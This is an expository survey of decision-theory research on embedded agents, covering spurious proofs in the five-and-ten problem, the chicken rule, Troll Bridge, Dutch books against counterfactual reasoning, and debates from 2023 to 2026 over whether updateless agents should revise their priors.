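3. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can establish this for itself, because the argument requires only the text of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P.
5. Given enough time, the agent finds that proof and takes 5.

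Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Each step is valid, and P is true. The agent's mistake is to treat a true conditional as a counterfactual. If it had taken the 10, it would have got 10.

The agent predicted that taking 5 would pay 5, so the result gives it no reason to reconsider. A more optimistic prior might have led the cautious learner to try the risky action, but it would not help this agent, which has no uncertainty about the bills.

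Removing the agent's built-in default does not reliably avoid the problem. Without it, the agent would look for any proof of each action's payoff, starting with the shortest, and take the better action. In the simple case it would take the 10, because the true payoffs follow almost immediately from the world's program. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, shows that this can fail if the world's program runs a long calculation before it returns the 10. A spurious proof may then be shorter than the natural one, because it can ignore the calculation that the natural proof has to work through.

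The same post describes an agent that takes advice from a separate program and checks every proof it receives. If the adviser searches for a proof that the smaller bill is best, Löb's theorem guarantees that it will find one, and the agent will accept it. This matters for Dai's 2009 proposal, which left open how the agent's "mathematical intuition" would work, because a component that produces only valid arguments can still lead the agent to the wrong action.

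### Uncertainty about one's own choice

An agent that uses conditional probabilities has a different problem. If it is certain it will take the 5, its probability of getting 10 given that it takes the 10 is 0/0, which is undefined.

No physical agent can be certain what it will do, since its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant reply that this uncertainty lets the agent estimate the value of an action it almost certainly won't take, but doesn't ensure that the estimate is sensible. They imagine an agent that almost always takes the left of two paths. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and in that case it would be insane and likely to do other harmful things. It therefore expects going right to end badly. If that expectation is its only reason for going left, it has made the same kind of mistake as the agent that takes the 5.

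A commenter on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018) suggested having the agent take each bill with at least a tiny probability ε. Suppose the agent has proved that taking the 10 pays nothing. It then takes the 5 with probability 1 − ε and expects 5 − 5ε. The true average is 5 + 5ε, because the 10 does pay 10. Proving that the 10 pays nothing no longer makes that claim true, so the argument from Löb's theorem fails.

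Garrabrant answered that the repair works because the agent sometimes actually takes the 10, not just because it is uncertain. He also gave a case in which he thought the repair would fail. Two agents with the same program each choose a bill, and both get nothing if their choices differ. An agent that takes the 10 with probability p values its choice at 5 + 5p if it can prove that its twin will match it. If it can also prove that its twin will take the 5, it also arrives at a value of 5 − 5p. If the agents are programmed to fall back on the 5 when their proofs conflict, both take the 5. The commenter replied that the agent could never prove that its twin would match it, because each has its own small chance of doing something else.

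### Forced exploration

The usual way to make an agent occasionally take every action is epsilon-exploration, in which it acts at random with a small probability ε. Suppose the agent faces the two bills a thousand times, and in 2% of the rounds it tosses a coin to choose between them. It will take the 10 about ten times and receive 10 each time. If it learns from these rounds, it will soon prefer the 10, and after that the random choices will cost it about 0.05 per round.

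This repair changes the agent's procedure but not its prior. The agent gets a better estimate by conditioning on observations that the old procedure would never have produced. The repair works only if the agent cannot predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploratory rounds as a separate kind of situation and learn nothing from them about ordinary rounds.

Exploration is dangerous where some actions are traps, and it may measure the wrong thing even where no action is irreversible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that explores in this way and applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its program and wants someone who would not steal. She might fail to foresee a single random theft, or might excuse it as an anomaly, so the agent could learn from exploration that stealing pays. But if the agent made stealing its normal practice, she would see this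 in the program and reject it. The agent would have correctly estimated what happens when it steals unpredictably, but would wrongly expect the same result if it were the kind of agent that steals.

### The chicken rule

Another repair concerns what the agent can prove about itself. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) presents an agent with an imaginary device that can determine whether a sentence has a proof of any length. The agent follows three steps.

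1. If its formal system proves that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action, it finds a payoff that the system proves will follow. If it cannot find one for every action, it gives up.
3. It takes the action with the highest payoff.

The first step is the chicken rule, which Vladimir Nesov devised and its inventors describe as playing chicken with the universe. If the agent has two actions, it does the opposite of whatever it can prove it will do.

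In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the system proved that taking the 10 pays 0. It can also prove from the world's program that taking the 10 pays 10. An action the agent takes cannot have both payoffs, so the system would prove that the agent does not take the 10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take the 10, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system proves only truths, so it never proves the spurious payoff. The agent finds the payoffs 5 and 10 and takes the 10.

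The post applies the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. The agent proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, and it can prove no other payoffs for these actions, so it takes one box.

The chicken rule changes the agent's procedure, although an agent whose proof system is sound never triggers it. The agent's axioms about logic and the world stay the same, but it also reasons about its own program, so adding a line to the program changes what it can prove. This removes the false estimate without the agent learning anything new about the bills.

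A consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent cannot rule out that the rule will one day make it take an inferior action because the system has proved that it would not. As a side effect, the agent's estimate for that action may describe a situation in which its own logic has failed. This is harmless with the two bills, because each pays the same amount either way.

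### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which the difference matters. It first appeared in abstract form in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, as an objection to the idea that proof length could be used to tell genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones. Demski's essay *Troll Bridge* (2019) retells it as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the first version, a bad reason means that the agent's logic is inconsistent.

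| | Agent's logic is consistent | Agent's logic is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | −10 |
| Do not cross | 0 | 0 |

The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. The argument against crossing goes as follows.

1. Suppose arithmetic proves that if the agent crosses, it gets −10. Suppose also that the agent does cross.
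2. According to its program, the agent would cross only if it had also proved that crossing pays 0 or 10.
3. Arithmetic then proves two different payoffs for crossing, which implies that the agent does not cross. But the agent does cross, and arithmetic can confirm this by tracing the program. Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if arithmetic proves that crossing pays −10, crossing does pay −10. The agent can prove this statement in arithmetic, and by Löb's theorem arithmetic then proves that crossing pays −10.

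The agent compares −10 for crossing with 0 for staying, so it stays. If arithmetic is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, crossing would have been worth 10.

Demski objects to this agent's reasoning because it is certain that crossing the bridge would cause an explosion, when it ought to be unsure. He does not blame it for staying put. It acts only on proofs and cannot prove that its logic is consistent, so it has no guarantee that crossing is safe.

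Demski shows that an agent that weighs probabilities makes the same choice, although we might expect it to do better. This agent assigns probability 1 to whatever it can prove. If it assigns probability 0 to crossing or to staying, it takes that action, which is the chicken rule in terms of probability. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected value conditional on taking it, and it stays in a tie. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

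Suppose again that the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, and that it crosses. Since −10 is less than the 0 it would get by not crossing, it must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. As before, this shows that if the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing yields −10.

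The next table compares the agent's estimate with an ordinary calculation. The ordinary calculation multiplies 10 by the probability that the agent's logic is sound enough for a safe crossing, and −10 by the probability that it is not.

| Probability that the logic fails | Value of crossing by the ordinary calculation | Value the agent assigns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −8 | −10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −10 |
| 0.1 | 8 | −10 |
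| One in a million | 9.99998 | −10 |

### Why no prior helps

Demski would find it reasonable for an agent to stay off the bridge because it thought its logic was probably inconsistent. But this agent stays off however unlikely it initially thinks an inconsistency is. It would still refuse to cross if the explosion meant losing only a millionth of a unit, because it is certain that crossing would lead to the explosion.

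He contrasts it with a simple learning agent that does no logical reasoning and faces a troll that punishes exploration. If that agent starts out pessimistic, it crosses only to explore, and every attempt ends badly, so it never learns that crossing can be safe. If it starts out optimistic, it crosses without needing to explore and always gets 10, so a different prior would prevent the failure.

Experience does not protect the reasoning agent either. Demski considers an agent that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, explores at random, and faces the bridge repeatedly. It may cross for a long time, collecting 10 on each ordinary crossing and appearing to have learned that the bridge is safe, until it finds the proof and stops crossing.

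A commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane. To cross, the agent would have to prove that crossing was a good idea, and therefore that its own logic was consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can prove. Demski replied that an agent should not judge an action by assuming that only an insane agent would take it. A chess player evaluating a move has to work out what the move leads to. If they assumed that anyone who made it would play terribly for the rest of the game, they might reject a good move only because they were not going to make it. Demski also found it odd that the agent reasons as if crossing a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

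The chicken rule blocks the spurious proof about the $10 bill, but in the bridge problem the troll can punish an agent for crossing because of the rule. Without the rule, the more common spurious proofs return. Forced exploration has the same weakness, because the troll can punish random crossings.

### A Dutch book against disagreeing estimates

An EDT agent and the proof-based agent both treat an action as information, adding "I cross" to what they know and seeing what follows. An obvious alternative is to estimate the effects of crossing separately, as a causal theory does, so that a proof about crossing need not determine the decision. In 2020 Demski argued that there is a limit to how far such estimates can differ from those obtained by conditioning on the action.

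The argument applies to any agent that values actions by counterfactual expectations, whatever those expectations are based on. It uses a Dutch book, a series of bets that the agent accepts one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose the agent faces a small version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. The visible box contains 1, and the other contains 10 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. The agent has not yet decided and gives each choice a probability of 0.5.

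| Choice | Counterfactual expectation, contents held fixed | Conditional expectation |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 5 | 10 |
| Both boxes | 6 | 1 |

1. Before the choice, a bookmaker offers a ticket. If the agent takes both boxes, the ticket pays 6 minus whatever the boxes contain. If the agent takes one box, the ticket pays nothing.
2. The agent does not think that buying the ticket will affect its later choice, so it bets by its ordinary probabilities. It values the ticket at 0.5 × (6 − 1) = 2.5 and gladly buys it for 0.2.
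3. As the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for 0.1. If the agent considers taking both boxes, its counterfactual expectation for their contents is 6, so the ticket seems worthless. If it considers taking one box, the ticket is void. It therefore sells in either case.
4. The agent has lost 0.1 and has no ticket.

In general, the agent will pay up to the probability of the action times the difference between the two expectations. The bookmaker needs no private knowledge and can keep the stakes too small to affect which box the agent chooses.

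Demski argues that the agent makes no new observation between buying and selling the ticket, and that it will sell no matter what it decides. This is a reply to the possible defense that the agent learns in between what it is about to do. An agent that knows it will sell a ticket at a loss in every case should not have bought it.

A more serious limitation is that the argument requires the action to have a positive probability. If the agent is already certain that it will take both boxes, a bet on its taking one box is worth nothing to it, and the argument shows only that the two expectations should agree for the action it takes. Demski thinks that real agents are seldom so certain, because they have not finished their own calculations when they place the bet, and that a theory of rational choice should also give good advice to agents that are uncertain for other reasons. One critic replied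 that if an action has a positive probability only because the agent sometimes explores at random, the agent has no chance to sell the ticket in the cases where it matters, and so would have made a reasonable bet on its own exploration.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) also describes a way to take money from an agent that follows causal decision theory. In the first scenario, the agent faces a single choice and loses money on average by following the theory. The second scenario extends this to a Dutch book spread over time.

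### Two estimates that agree without being the same

An EDT agent avoids the Dutch book because its counterfactual expectations are its conditional ones, so the two can never differ. But it refuses to cross the bridge. In 2021 Demski proposed that the two expectations should agree in every situation an agent really faces, but that the agent should not compute one from the other.

To see how this would help with the troll, suppose the agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations for crossing are both 10, so the bookmaker has no gap to exploit. The argument for an explosion begins by supposing that the agent has proved that crossing yields −10. Its conditional expectation would then fall to −10, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at 10, because nothing in the agent's rules ties that expectation to the proof. So even with such a proof, the agent might cross because crossing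 looked good, and the troll doesn't punish crossing for that reason.

It no longer follows that the bridge would explode, so Löb's theorem can't be applied. The agent never finds a proof that crossing is bad, so its conditional expectation never falls, and it crosses and gets 10. The two expectations differ only under a supposition that turns out to be false.

The troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever an agent crosses because of a counterfactual expectation that differs from its conditional one. Demski considers this a different problem. Such a troll would punish any agent that did not decide as EDT does, and EDT does not cross, so no agent could cross safely and not crossing would be correct.

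Demski said he had not constructed a full theory with these properties. He started from a very permissive view that accepts almost any counterfactual beliefs, much as probability theory permits many priors. Its one firm requirement is that when the agent takes an action, what the agent believed would follow must match what happens. The agent has no chicken rule and does not explore at random. It experiments only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting. Demski then used a repeated Newcomb problem to argue that this view permits too much.

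### A belief that no observation tests

The agent plays the small Newcomb game repeatedly. Let p be the probability it gives to taking one box on a particular round. It considers two hypotheses, the physical hypothesis that the contents of the boxes stay the same whatever it does and the logical hypothesis that the contents match its choice.

| p | Physical hypothesis: one box | Physical hypothesis: both | Logical hypothesis: one box | Logical hypothesis: both |
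|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

When the agent is certain of its choice, the hypotheses predict the same payoff for the action it takes and different payoffs only for the other action, so playing the round tests neither hypothesis. A round in which the agent is undecided looks more promising as a test, because the hypotheses then predict different payoffs for both actions and the logical hypothesis always predicts the true payoff.

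Suppose the agent is undecided, takes one box, and receives 10. Its estimate for one-boxing has to move to 10. It also now knows that the opaque box was full, so if it mostly believes the physical hypothesis, it concludes that taking both boxes would have paid 11, and its estimate for two-boxing rises from 6 to 11. Under the logical hypothesis, taking both boxes would have paid 1, but nothing that happens in the round can confirm this.

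If the agent takes both boxes in the next round, it receives 1. The physical hypothesis also explains this, since the predictor must have left the box empty. The agent can keep believing forever that, whenever it took one box, it could have had 11 by taking both, although nobody who plays this game ever gets 11. Conditioning cannot remove the belief, because each new payoff fits it.

Demski regarded this as a failure to learn. Eisenstat had once defended the agent's beliefs as reasonable. For example, an agent might suspect that the predictor fills the box only if the agent one-boxes as an experiment rather than for the money, and no experiment could refute this suspicion.

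Demski thought a different kind of bet might solve the problem. The agent's hypotheses would compete by betting on its payoffs, and any bet on an action would be refunded if the agent did something else. Suppose the agent is undecided. If it takes one box, the physical hypothesis has predicted a payoff of 5 and the logical hypothesis 10, so the logical hypothesis wins. If it takes both boxes, the physical hypothesis has predicted 6 and the logical hypothesis 1, and the logical hypothesis wins again. The belief about a payoff of 11 never receives credit, because bets on the untaken action are refunded.

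Ordinary conditional probability already works much like this, but it also responds to proofs, so an agent that used it would again fear the bridge. Demski wanted bets that the agent refunds in the same way but that need not respond to a proof that an action leads to disaster. Such bets would require giving up the usual definition of conditional probability as a ratio, even when the ratio has a value. He left open how to construct them.

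### Changing the past along with the decision

Part of the difficulty comes from imagining that an agent with a fixed program does something the program does not do. Soares and Fallenstein call statements about logically impossible situations "counterpossibles" and argue that a decision theory for embedded agents needs them. Two other writers tried to avoid counterpossibles by changing what the agent supposes about its own past.

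In 2019 Chris Leong distinguished two ways of imagining a different choice. In a "decision counterfactual", only the choice changes. An agent that is going to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma remains a defector until the last moment, then inexplicably cooperates. In a "raw counterfactual", the past changes too, so the agent was a cooperator all along. This resembles the backtracking reading of Newcomb's problem. Leong holds that a decision counterfactual is a convenient approximation to a raw one and usually gives the same answer. The approximation fails in Newcomb's problem because changing the agent's past also changes what the predictor saw.

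When only one choice is consistent with what an agent knows about itself, Leong proposes that the agent set aside some of that knowledge. In the five-and-ten problem, it forgets that it maximises money and remembers only that it takes the 5 with some probability q. Its expected payoff is then 5q + 10(1 − q), which is highest when q is 0, so it takes the 10 without exploration.

The agent has to choose carefully what to forget. Suppose that after Newcomb's problem a one-boxer will choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and a two-boxer will choose between nothing and $10 million. An agent that has forgotten how it makes decisions cannot tell what it would take at the second stage, so it cannot value its options at the first. Leong proposes comparing plans that cover all the choices. Taking both boxes and then the $10 million brings $10,001,000, while the best plan that starts with one box brings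 $1,002,000. A critic objected that forgetting helps a theorist make a trivial problem meaningful, while an agent that knows its own program still has to decide with that knowledge.

### A different action means a different program

Jessica Taylor proposed a related solution in 2020. She imagines a robot that reads its own program, A, and then takes action X. Afterwards it runs A on a computer and finds that A always outputs X in that situation. The robot still feels it could have taken action Y, but a world in which A outputs Y is logically impossible.

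Taylor points out that a deterministic program produces only one policy. If the robot had taken Y, it would have had a different policy and therefore a different program, B, which it would have read when it looked at its source code. So the question "what if I had taken Y?" is also a question about which program the robot runs. She calls this view policy-dependent source code.

Taylor's view blocks the spurious proof about the $10 bill. That proof relies on the fact that program A takes the 5, which makes "the agent takes the 10" a contradiction. On Taylor's view, an agent that considers taking the 10 supposes that it is running some other program, so what A does doesn't matter and the agent needs no chicken rule. Because the supposition covers the whole policy, the view leads naturally to UDT. The drawback is that what the agent sees when it reads its program depends on everything it will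 ever do.

Demski objected that the worlds in which the agent has another program may differ greatly from the real one. Suppose an agent has chosen many times between going left, which always yields 10, and going right, which yields 5. To consider going right, it has to imagine a program that goes right despite this experience. Someone might be more likely to build such a program in worlds where going right yields a lot. If going right yields 100 in a tenth of the worlds with such a program and 5 in the rest, its expected value is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5, so the agent goes right and gets 5.

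Demski suspected that the agent might never stop doing this. Among the programs it can imagine being, some almost always go left but go right whenever they have done so too rarely. If about one in ten of these is in a very rewarding world, the agent might keep going right about a tenth of the time to resemble that one. He admitted that this part of his argument was loose.

Taylor replied that the alternative was even stranger, because it is much harder to imagine a program built to maximise money going right than to imagine that the agent has some other goal or does not maximise anything. She accepted that such worlds might be odd in a way that causes problems, and did not claim to have a finished theory. A reader suggested imagining the smallest possible change, a program identical to A except for its output in this one situation. Taylor agreed this was one version of her view. It keeps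 the imagined world close to the real one, but a troll could treat a special exception in the program as a bad reason to cross the bridge.

### Choosing a counterfactual by its results

Nisan Stiennon let the agent choose how to form counterfactuals and judged that choice by the utility it brings. In his model, the agent reports an expected payoff for each action. The environment usually carries out the action with the highest estimate, but in exploratory rounds, which occur with a small probability ε, it carries out a random one. Before reporting, the agent receives a signal that depends on both the state of the world and whether the round is exploratory.

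If the agent conditions on the signal, it learns that the round is an ordinary one. Any action it is certain not to take in such a round then has probability 0, so the expectation conditional on that action is undefined. If the agent ignores the signal, it can't use it to learn about the state.

Stiennon's agent uses the signal to estimate the state, then sets aside the fact that the round is ordinary. It can then consider every action, because exploration could have led to any of them. But it must know which exploratory rounds had the same state as the current one. Suppose ordinary rounds show red or blue, exploratory rounds show a circle or a square, and the agent isn't told which color goes with which shape. If red and the circle indicate the same state, then when the agent sees red, it can learn from the circle rounds what reward an untaken action would bring. If red goes with the square,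 it should use the square rounds instead.

The agent picks the matching with the highest expected utility under its prior. Stiennon requires the prior to describe the agent's own behaviour correctly, which keeps this rule from rewarding wishful thinking. If a matching made a poor action look good, the agent would take that action, and the prior would already include the disappointing payoff.

Stiennon proves that the agent gets the highest utility available in this model. Its estimate for the action it takes is also nearly correct. In ordinary rounds, the error is below 4√ε times the largest possible payoff with probability at least 1 − √ε. If ε is 0.0001 and the largest possible payoff is 10, the estimate is within 0.4 of the truth at least 99% of the time.

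The model cannot represent Troll Bridge, because its payoffs depend only on the state and the action, while the troll's response depends on why the agent acted. Stiennon expected that his agent would still avoid crossing if the model were extended to include the troll. The agent also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. The model gives the agent an accurate prior, so it never has to correct a bad one.

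## Whether an updateless agent should revise its prior, 2023 to 2026

An updateless agent judges its policies by the prior it had before it observed anything, so it can't correct a bad prior by conditioning. Since 2023, writers on updateless decision theory (UDT) have disagreed about whether such an agent may replace its prior instead. Replacing the prior is easiest to justify when it left something out altogether.

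### Chicken with an unforeseen opponent

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider awareness growth, in which an agent comes to conceive of a possibility that its prior did not represent at all. A player might discover a crucial rule halfway through a board game, for example. Conditioning doesn't help the player, because it only shifts probability among possibilities the player already had in mind. (Models of rational choice usually assume, as Hammond (2026) remarks in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, that the agent's model of the decision is complete and correct.)

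The main example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or dares. Alice plays against a predictor who foresees her whole policy, picks the best response to it and moves first. If the predictor swerves and Alice dares, she gets 0. If the predictor dares, she gets −1 by swerving and −10 by daring, because they crash. Alice knows of no other kind of opponent, so she commits to daring no matter what she sees, and expects the predictor to swerve.

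After the predictor dares, it occurs to Alice for the first time that a predictor might be "crazy", meaning that it dares whatever her policy is. If she is closed-minded, she ignores this possibility and keeps to her plan. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability p she should have given to a crazy predictor at the outset, had she thought of one. She then follows whichever policy consistent with her past actions would have been best under that prior.

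| Alice's policy if the predictor dares | Against an ordinary predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The open-minded Alice therefore swerves if p is above 1/10. If she thinks she should have treated the two kinds of predictor as equally likely, daring is worth −5 and she swerves. Macé and colleagues call that way of setting p unrealistic and suggest that she might instead consider what sort of evolutionary process could have produced her opponent.

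Alice has replaced her prior without conditioning the new one on what she saw. If p is 0.05, daring is worth −0.5, so she dares and crashes. She does this even though she can work out that the predictor must be crazy, because an ordinary one would have foreseen her policy and swerved. An agent that conditioned on seeing the predictor dare would swerve for any p, but ordinary predictors would foresee this and always dare against it.

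Closed-mindedness has the advantage that the agent never abandons a plan, but the plan may stop making sense. If Alice learned of a rule forbidding the action she had planned, her plan would give her no guidance.

### Making the agent aware on purpose

An ordinary predictor can take advantage of Alice's open-mindedness. If p is above 1/10, the predictor foresees that if it dares, Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it dares. She gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary's best strategy is to make the agent aware of something and the agent then does worse against that adversary than it would have with its old policy.

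They also define an agent that revises its policy only when doing so would not make it exploitable. In this game it keeps daring, so ordinary predictors leave it alone, but it crashes into every crazy one. When p is ½, it gets −5 on average, while the exploitable Alice gets −1. Macé and colleagues prefer to be exploitable, because an Alice who had known of both kinds of predictor from the start would also have chosen to swerve.

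Daniel Kokotajlo had earlier described "commitment races", in which agents hurry to bind themselves before their opponents do. He doubted that the proposal solves much, because an opponent could behave outrageously just to make the agent revise its prior, or could threaten an agent that had never thought of threats and get it to give in. A defender of the proposal answered that opponents gain only by telling the agent things it would have wanted to know in advance.

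That answer depends on the new prior being a good one. Suppose that only 1 predictor in 100 is crazy. Alice then loses 0.1 on average with a policy of daring and 1 with a policy of swerving. If an ordinary predictor's stunt is vivid enough to make her adopt a prior of ½, she will swerve and lose ten times as much as she needed to. Macé and colleagues take the method of setting priors as given, so their model doesn't settle the dispute.

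### What to believe once awareness has grown

In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule they called reverse Bayesianism, under which the probabilities of old possibilities should keep the same ratios to each other when an agent becomes aware of new ones. For example, someone might think tonight's film is twice as likely to be in German as in French, then realise it could be in Italian. If they give Italian a probability of ¼, German should fall from ⅔ to ½ and French from ⅓ to ¼.

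The rule places no direct limit on the probability of the new possibility, so Alice can't use it to determine whether p is above 1/10. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that rationality doesn't always require following it for the old possibilities either. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend points out that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, a possibility he hadn't considered. He now thinks an affair less likely relative to the two of them being warm friends, which seems reasonable. Physicists similarly changed their relative confidence in hypotheses about the speed of light after Einstein introduced special relativity.

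In both cases, the new possibility is added to the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson give a third example in which the agent only divides the old possibilities more finely. Someone going to the cinema knows that the film will be a thriller or a comedy, and then realises that its language might be easy or difficult. The filmgoer thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and so expects easy language, which they associate with thrillers. Suppose they first gave each genre a probability of 0.5. If they now give easy language a probability of 0.8, and a thriller a probability of 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is difficult, the probability of a thriller rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

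A defender of the rule could split this into two steps. The agent first becomes aware of the difficulty of the language, without changing the ratios, and then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that no event explains the second step. A defender could also say that the agent knew about the owner all along and merely corrected sloppy reasoning, but the agent could not have drawn the conclusion without the missing idea.

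If they are right, anyone who thinks of the new possibility first can profit from the agent. A ticket that pays $1 if the film is a comedy is worth $0.50 to the cinema-goer before they think of the language and $0.38 afterwards. A bookmaker who has already thought of it can sell them the ticket for $0.50, mention the language, and buy the ticket back for $0.38, gaining $0.12 whatever film is showing. A standard Dutch book doesn't require the bookmaker to know anything the agent doesn't, so this loss doesn't show that the agent was irrational. Alice has the same disadvantage against a predictor who knows more than she does.

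### Paying every week for one coin toss

A prior can also be bad because it gives too much weight to possibilities the agent should not take seriously. Demski's essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues that a UDT agent may need to revise such a prior too. It opens with a variation on counterfactual mugging, in which a UDT agent pays $100 after tails because the predictor would have given it $10,000 after heads.

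A week later, the predictor asks for another $100 and explains that it is using the same coin toss. It will return every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, it would have paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid after tails.

Each week's payment is still worth 4,950 by the agent's prior, so a UDT agent never stops paying. After a hundred weeks it has lost $10,000 and gained nothing. Demski assumes that later weeks count for less, to keep the totals finite. If each week counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, paying forever is worth 495,000 by the prior and costs 10,000 in the world where the coin landed tails. Demski expects many people who would happily pay at first to feel foolish by the hundredth week. He thinks this doubt is stronger if the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, because the agent would then be paying for the sake of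 a world that could not have existed.

Repeating the mugging may add little to the original problem. Several readers said that it amounts to a single mugging with higher stakes or a recurring fee, and Wei Dai thought it fine for the agent to keep paying. The agent learns nothing in the second week that is relevant to the bargain it accepted in the first. Demski came to agree that only people who already share his intuition would find the example persuasive.

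### Lizard World

Demski's other example concerns how an agent could acquire the right prior. Textbook problems specify the probabilities, but a real agent would have to learn that it was facing a counterfactual mugging, so it would need to start with a prior broad enough to cover many possible worlds. UDT would then pay the mugger only if none of those other worlds gave it a stronger reason to refuse.

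Suppose the agent starts out thinking that it might find itself on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards value conditioning for its own sake, and richly reward anyone whose policy is to act as a conditioning agent would, which includes refusing counterfactual muggings on Earth. Let λ be the prior probability of Lizard World and R the reward there. Paying the mugger is worth 4,950 on Earth, so a UDT agent refuses if

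λR > (1 − λ) × 4,950.

| Prior probability of Lizard World | Reward above which the agent refuses on Earth |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4,950 |
| 0.01 | $490,050 |
| One in a million | about $4.95 billion |

The agent refuses even if it has spent years on Earth and has conclusive evidence that it isn't in Lizard World. A policy that depends on which world it is in, as with the sandwiches, does not help, because the lizards reward the agent for what it would do on Earth.

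Dai replied that ordinary Bayesian agents have the same difficulty. An agent that believes a god will reward it after death for never eating apples may avoid apples all its life. He expected a reasonable prior to make such gods very improbable. Demski answered that UDT has both this problem and the lizard problem, and that the lizard problem is harder to solve because evidence about where the agent is can't remove the lizards' influence.

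The table partly supports Dai. If no reward can be worth more than $1 million to the agent, a single Lizard World has no effect unless its prior probability is above about 0.5%. However, a broad prior contains many strange worlds, and their effects add up. Another reader suggested that the effects would cancel out, with some worlds rewarding exactly what others punish. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case but thought complete cancellation unlikely. He still thought that a UDT agent whose designers had not considered the problem would often be influenced more by imaginary worlds than by what it knew about its own world.

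### Two definitions of learning

Demski offers two definitions of learning for an updateless agent. Let P₀ be the agent's prior and Pₙ the probabilities it would have if it conditioned P₀ on everything it observed up to time n.

- **Learning-UDT.** For every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ.
- **Eventual Learning.** At each time t, the agent follows UDT with P_f(t) as its prior, where f(t) never falls and eventually exceeds every number.

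An agent that satisfies Learning-UDT must eventually choose actions that are best according to P₀ and every later Pₙ. This is impossible in the repeated mugging, because paying every week is best according to P₀, but refusing is best according to Pₙ once n is large enough for Pₙ to include the result of the toss. The agent can satisfy the definition only if its prior rules out cases like this one.

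Eventual Learning does not require this of the prior, because it lets the agent stop using P₀. Suppose that in week t the agent uses its probabilities from week f(t), where f(t) is t/2 rounded down. The mugging begins in week 20, when the agent learns that the coin landed tails. From week 20 to week 39 it uses probabilities from before week 20, in which heads and tails are equally likely, so it pays $2,000 in all. In week 40 it starts using probabilities that reflect the result, and refuses to pay.

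If the predictor tosses a fresh coin each week, the same agent keeps paying. The probabilities it uses never take account of the latest toss, though they do come to include plenty of evidence about how the predictor behaves. Over a hundred weeks, it can expect to pay about $5,000 on fifty tails and receive about $500,000 on fifty heads. Demski wants this behaviour, but notes that his definitions alone don't guarantee it, since an agent with f(t) = t satisfies Eventual Learning, yet conditions on everything immediately and never pays.

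He argues that anyone who says UDT solves counterfactual mugging has assumed that the agent knows which problem it faces, but UDT can prevent the agent from acting on that knowledge. He does not claim that every rational agent must satisfy Eventual Learning.

### Changing the procedure

Eventual Learning changes the agent's decision procedure so that old ties between possible worlds stop affecting its choices. In a dialogue in Demski's essay, a critic objects that the agent would then want to rewrite itself. This happens under the half-age rule. In week 20, the agent still uses probabilities that make each payment worth 4,950, but it can foresee that it will stop paying in week 40. It would therefore bind itself to keep paying forever if it could.

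Demski replies that such an incentive counts against the rule only if you trust the prior that produces it. Choosing by policy is at least as good as conditioning in every case if the prior describes the world well, but if the prior is full of nonsense, the reasons for honouring an old tie may be no better than the lizards. He also doubts that UDT agents would do any better, and expects that one with a broad prior would probably rewrite itself too, out of ignorance.

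Martín Soto made a more general objection. An agent that conditions on a fact may meet someone who punishes it for doing so, but an agent that refuses to condition may be stuck with a mistake forever. In his view, no method can tell safe updates from unsafe ones for all priors and environments. Someone could punish the agent even for revising its beliefs about which prior to endorse, since that revision is also an event in the world. He would give up on a general solution and study which updates are dangerous in the environment people live in.

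Demski thought the repeated mugging allowed a compromise in which an agent pays some of the time and gets part of the benefit without sacrificing too much in any one world. Soto answered that this only spreads the choice over many decisions, and that in each one the agent still either uses what it knows or does not. The half-age agent illustrates both points. By the prior, its twenty payments are worth $99,000, and it loses only $2,000 after tails. But in week 39 it pays for the sake of a world it knows isn't real, and in week 40 it breaks a bargain it would have accepted earlier.

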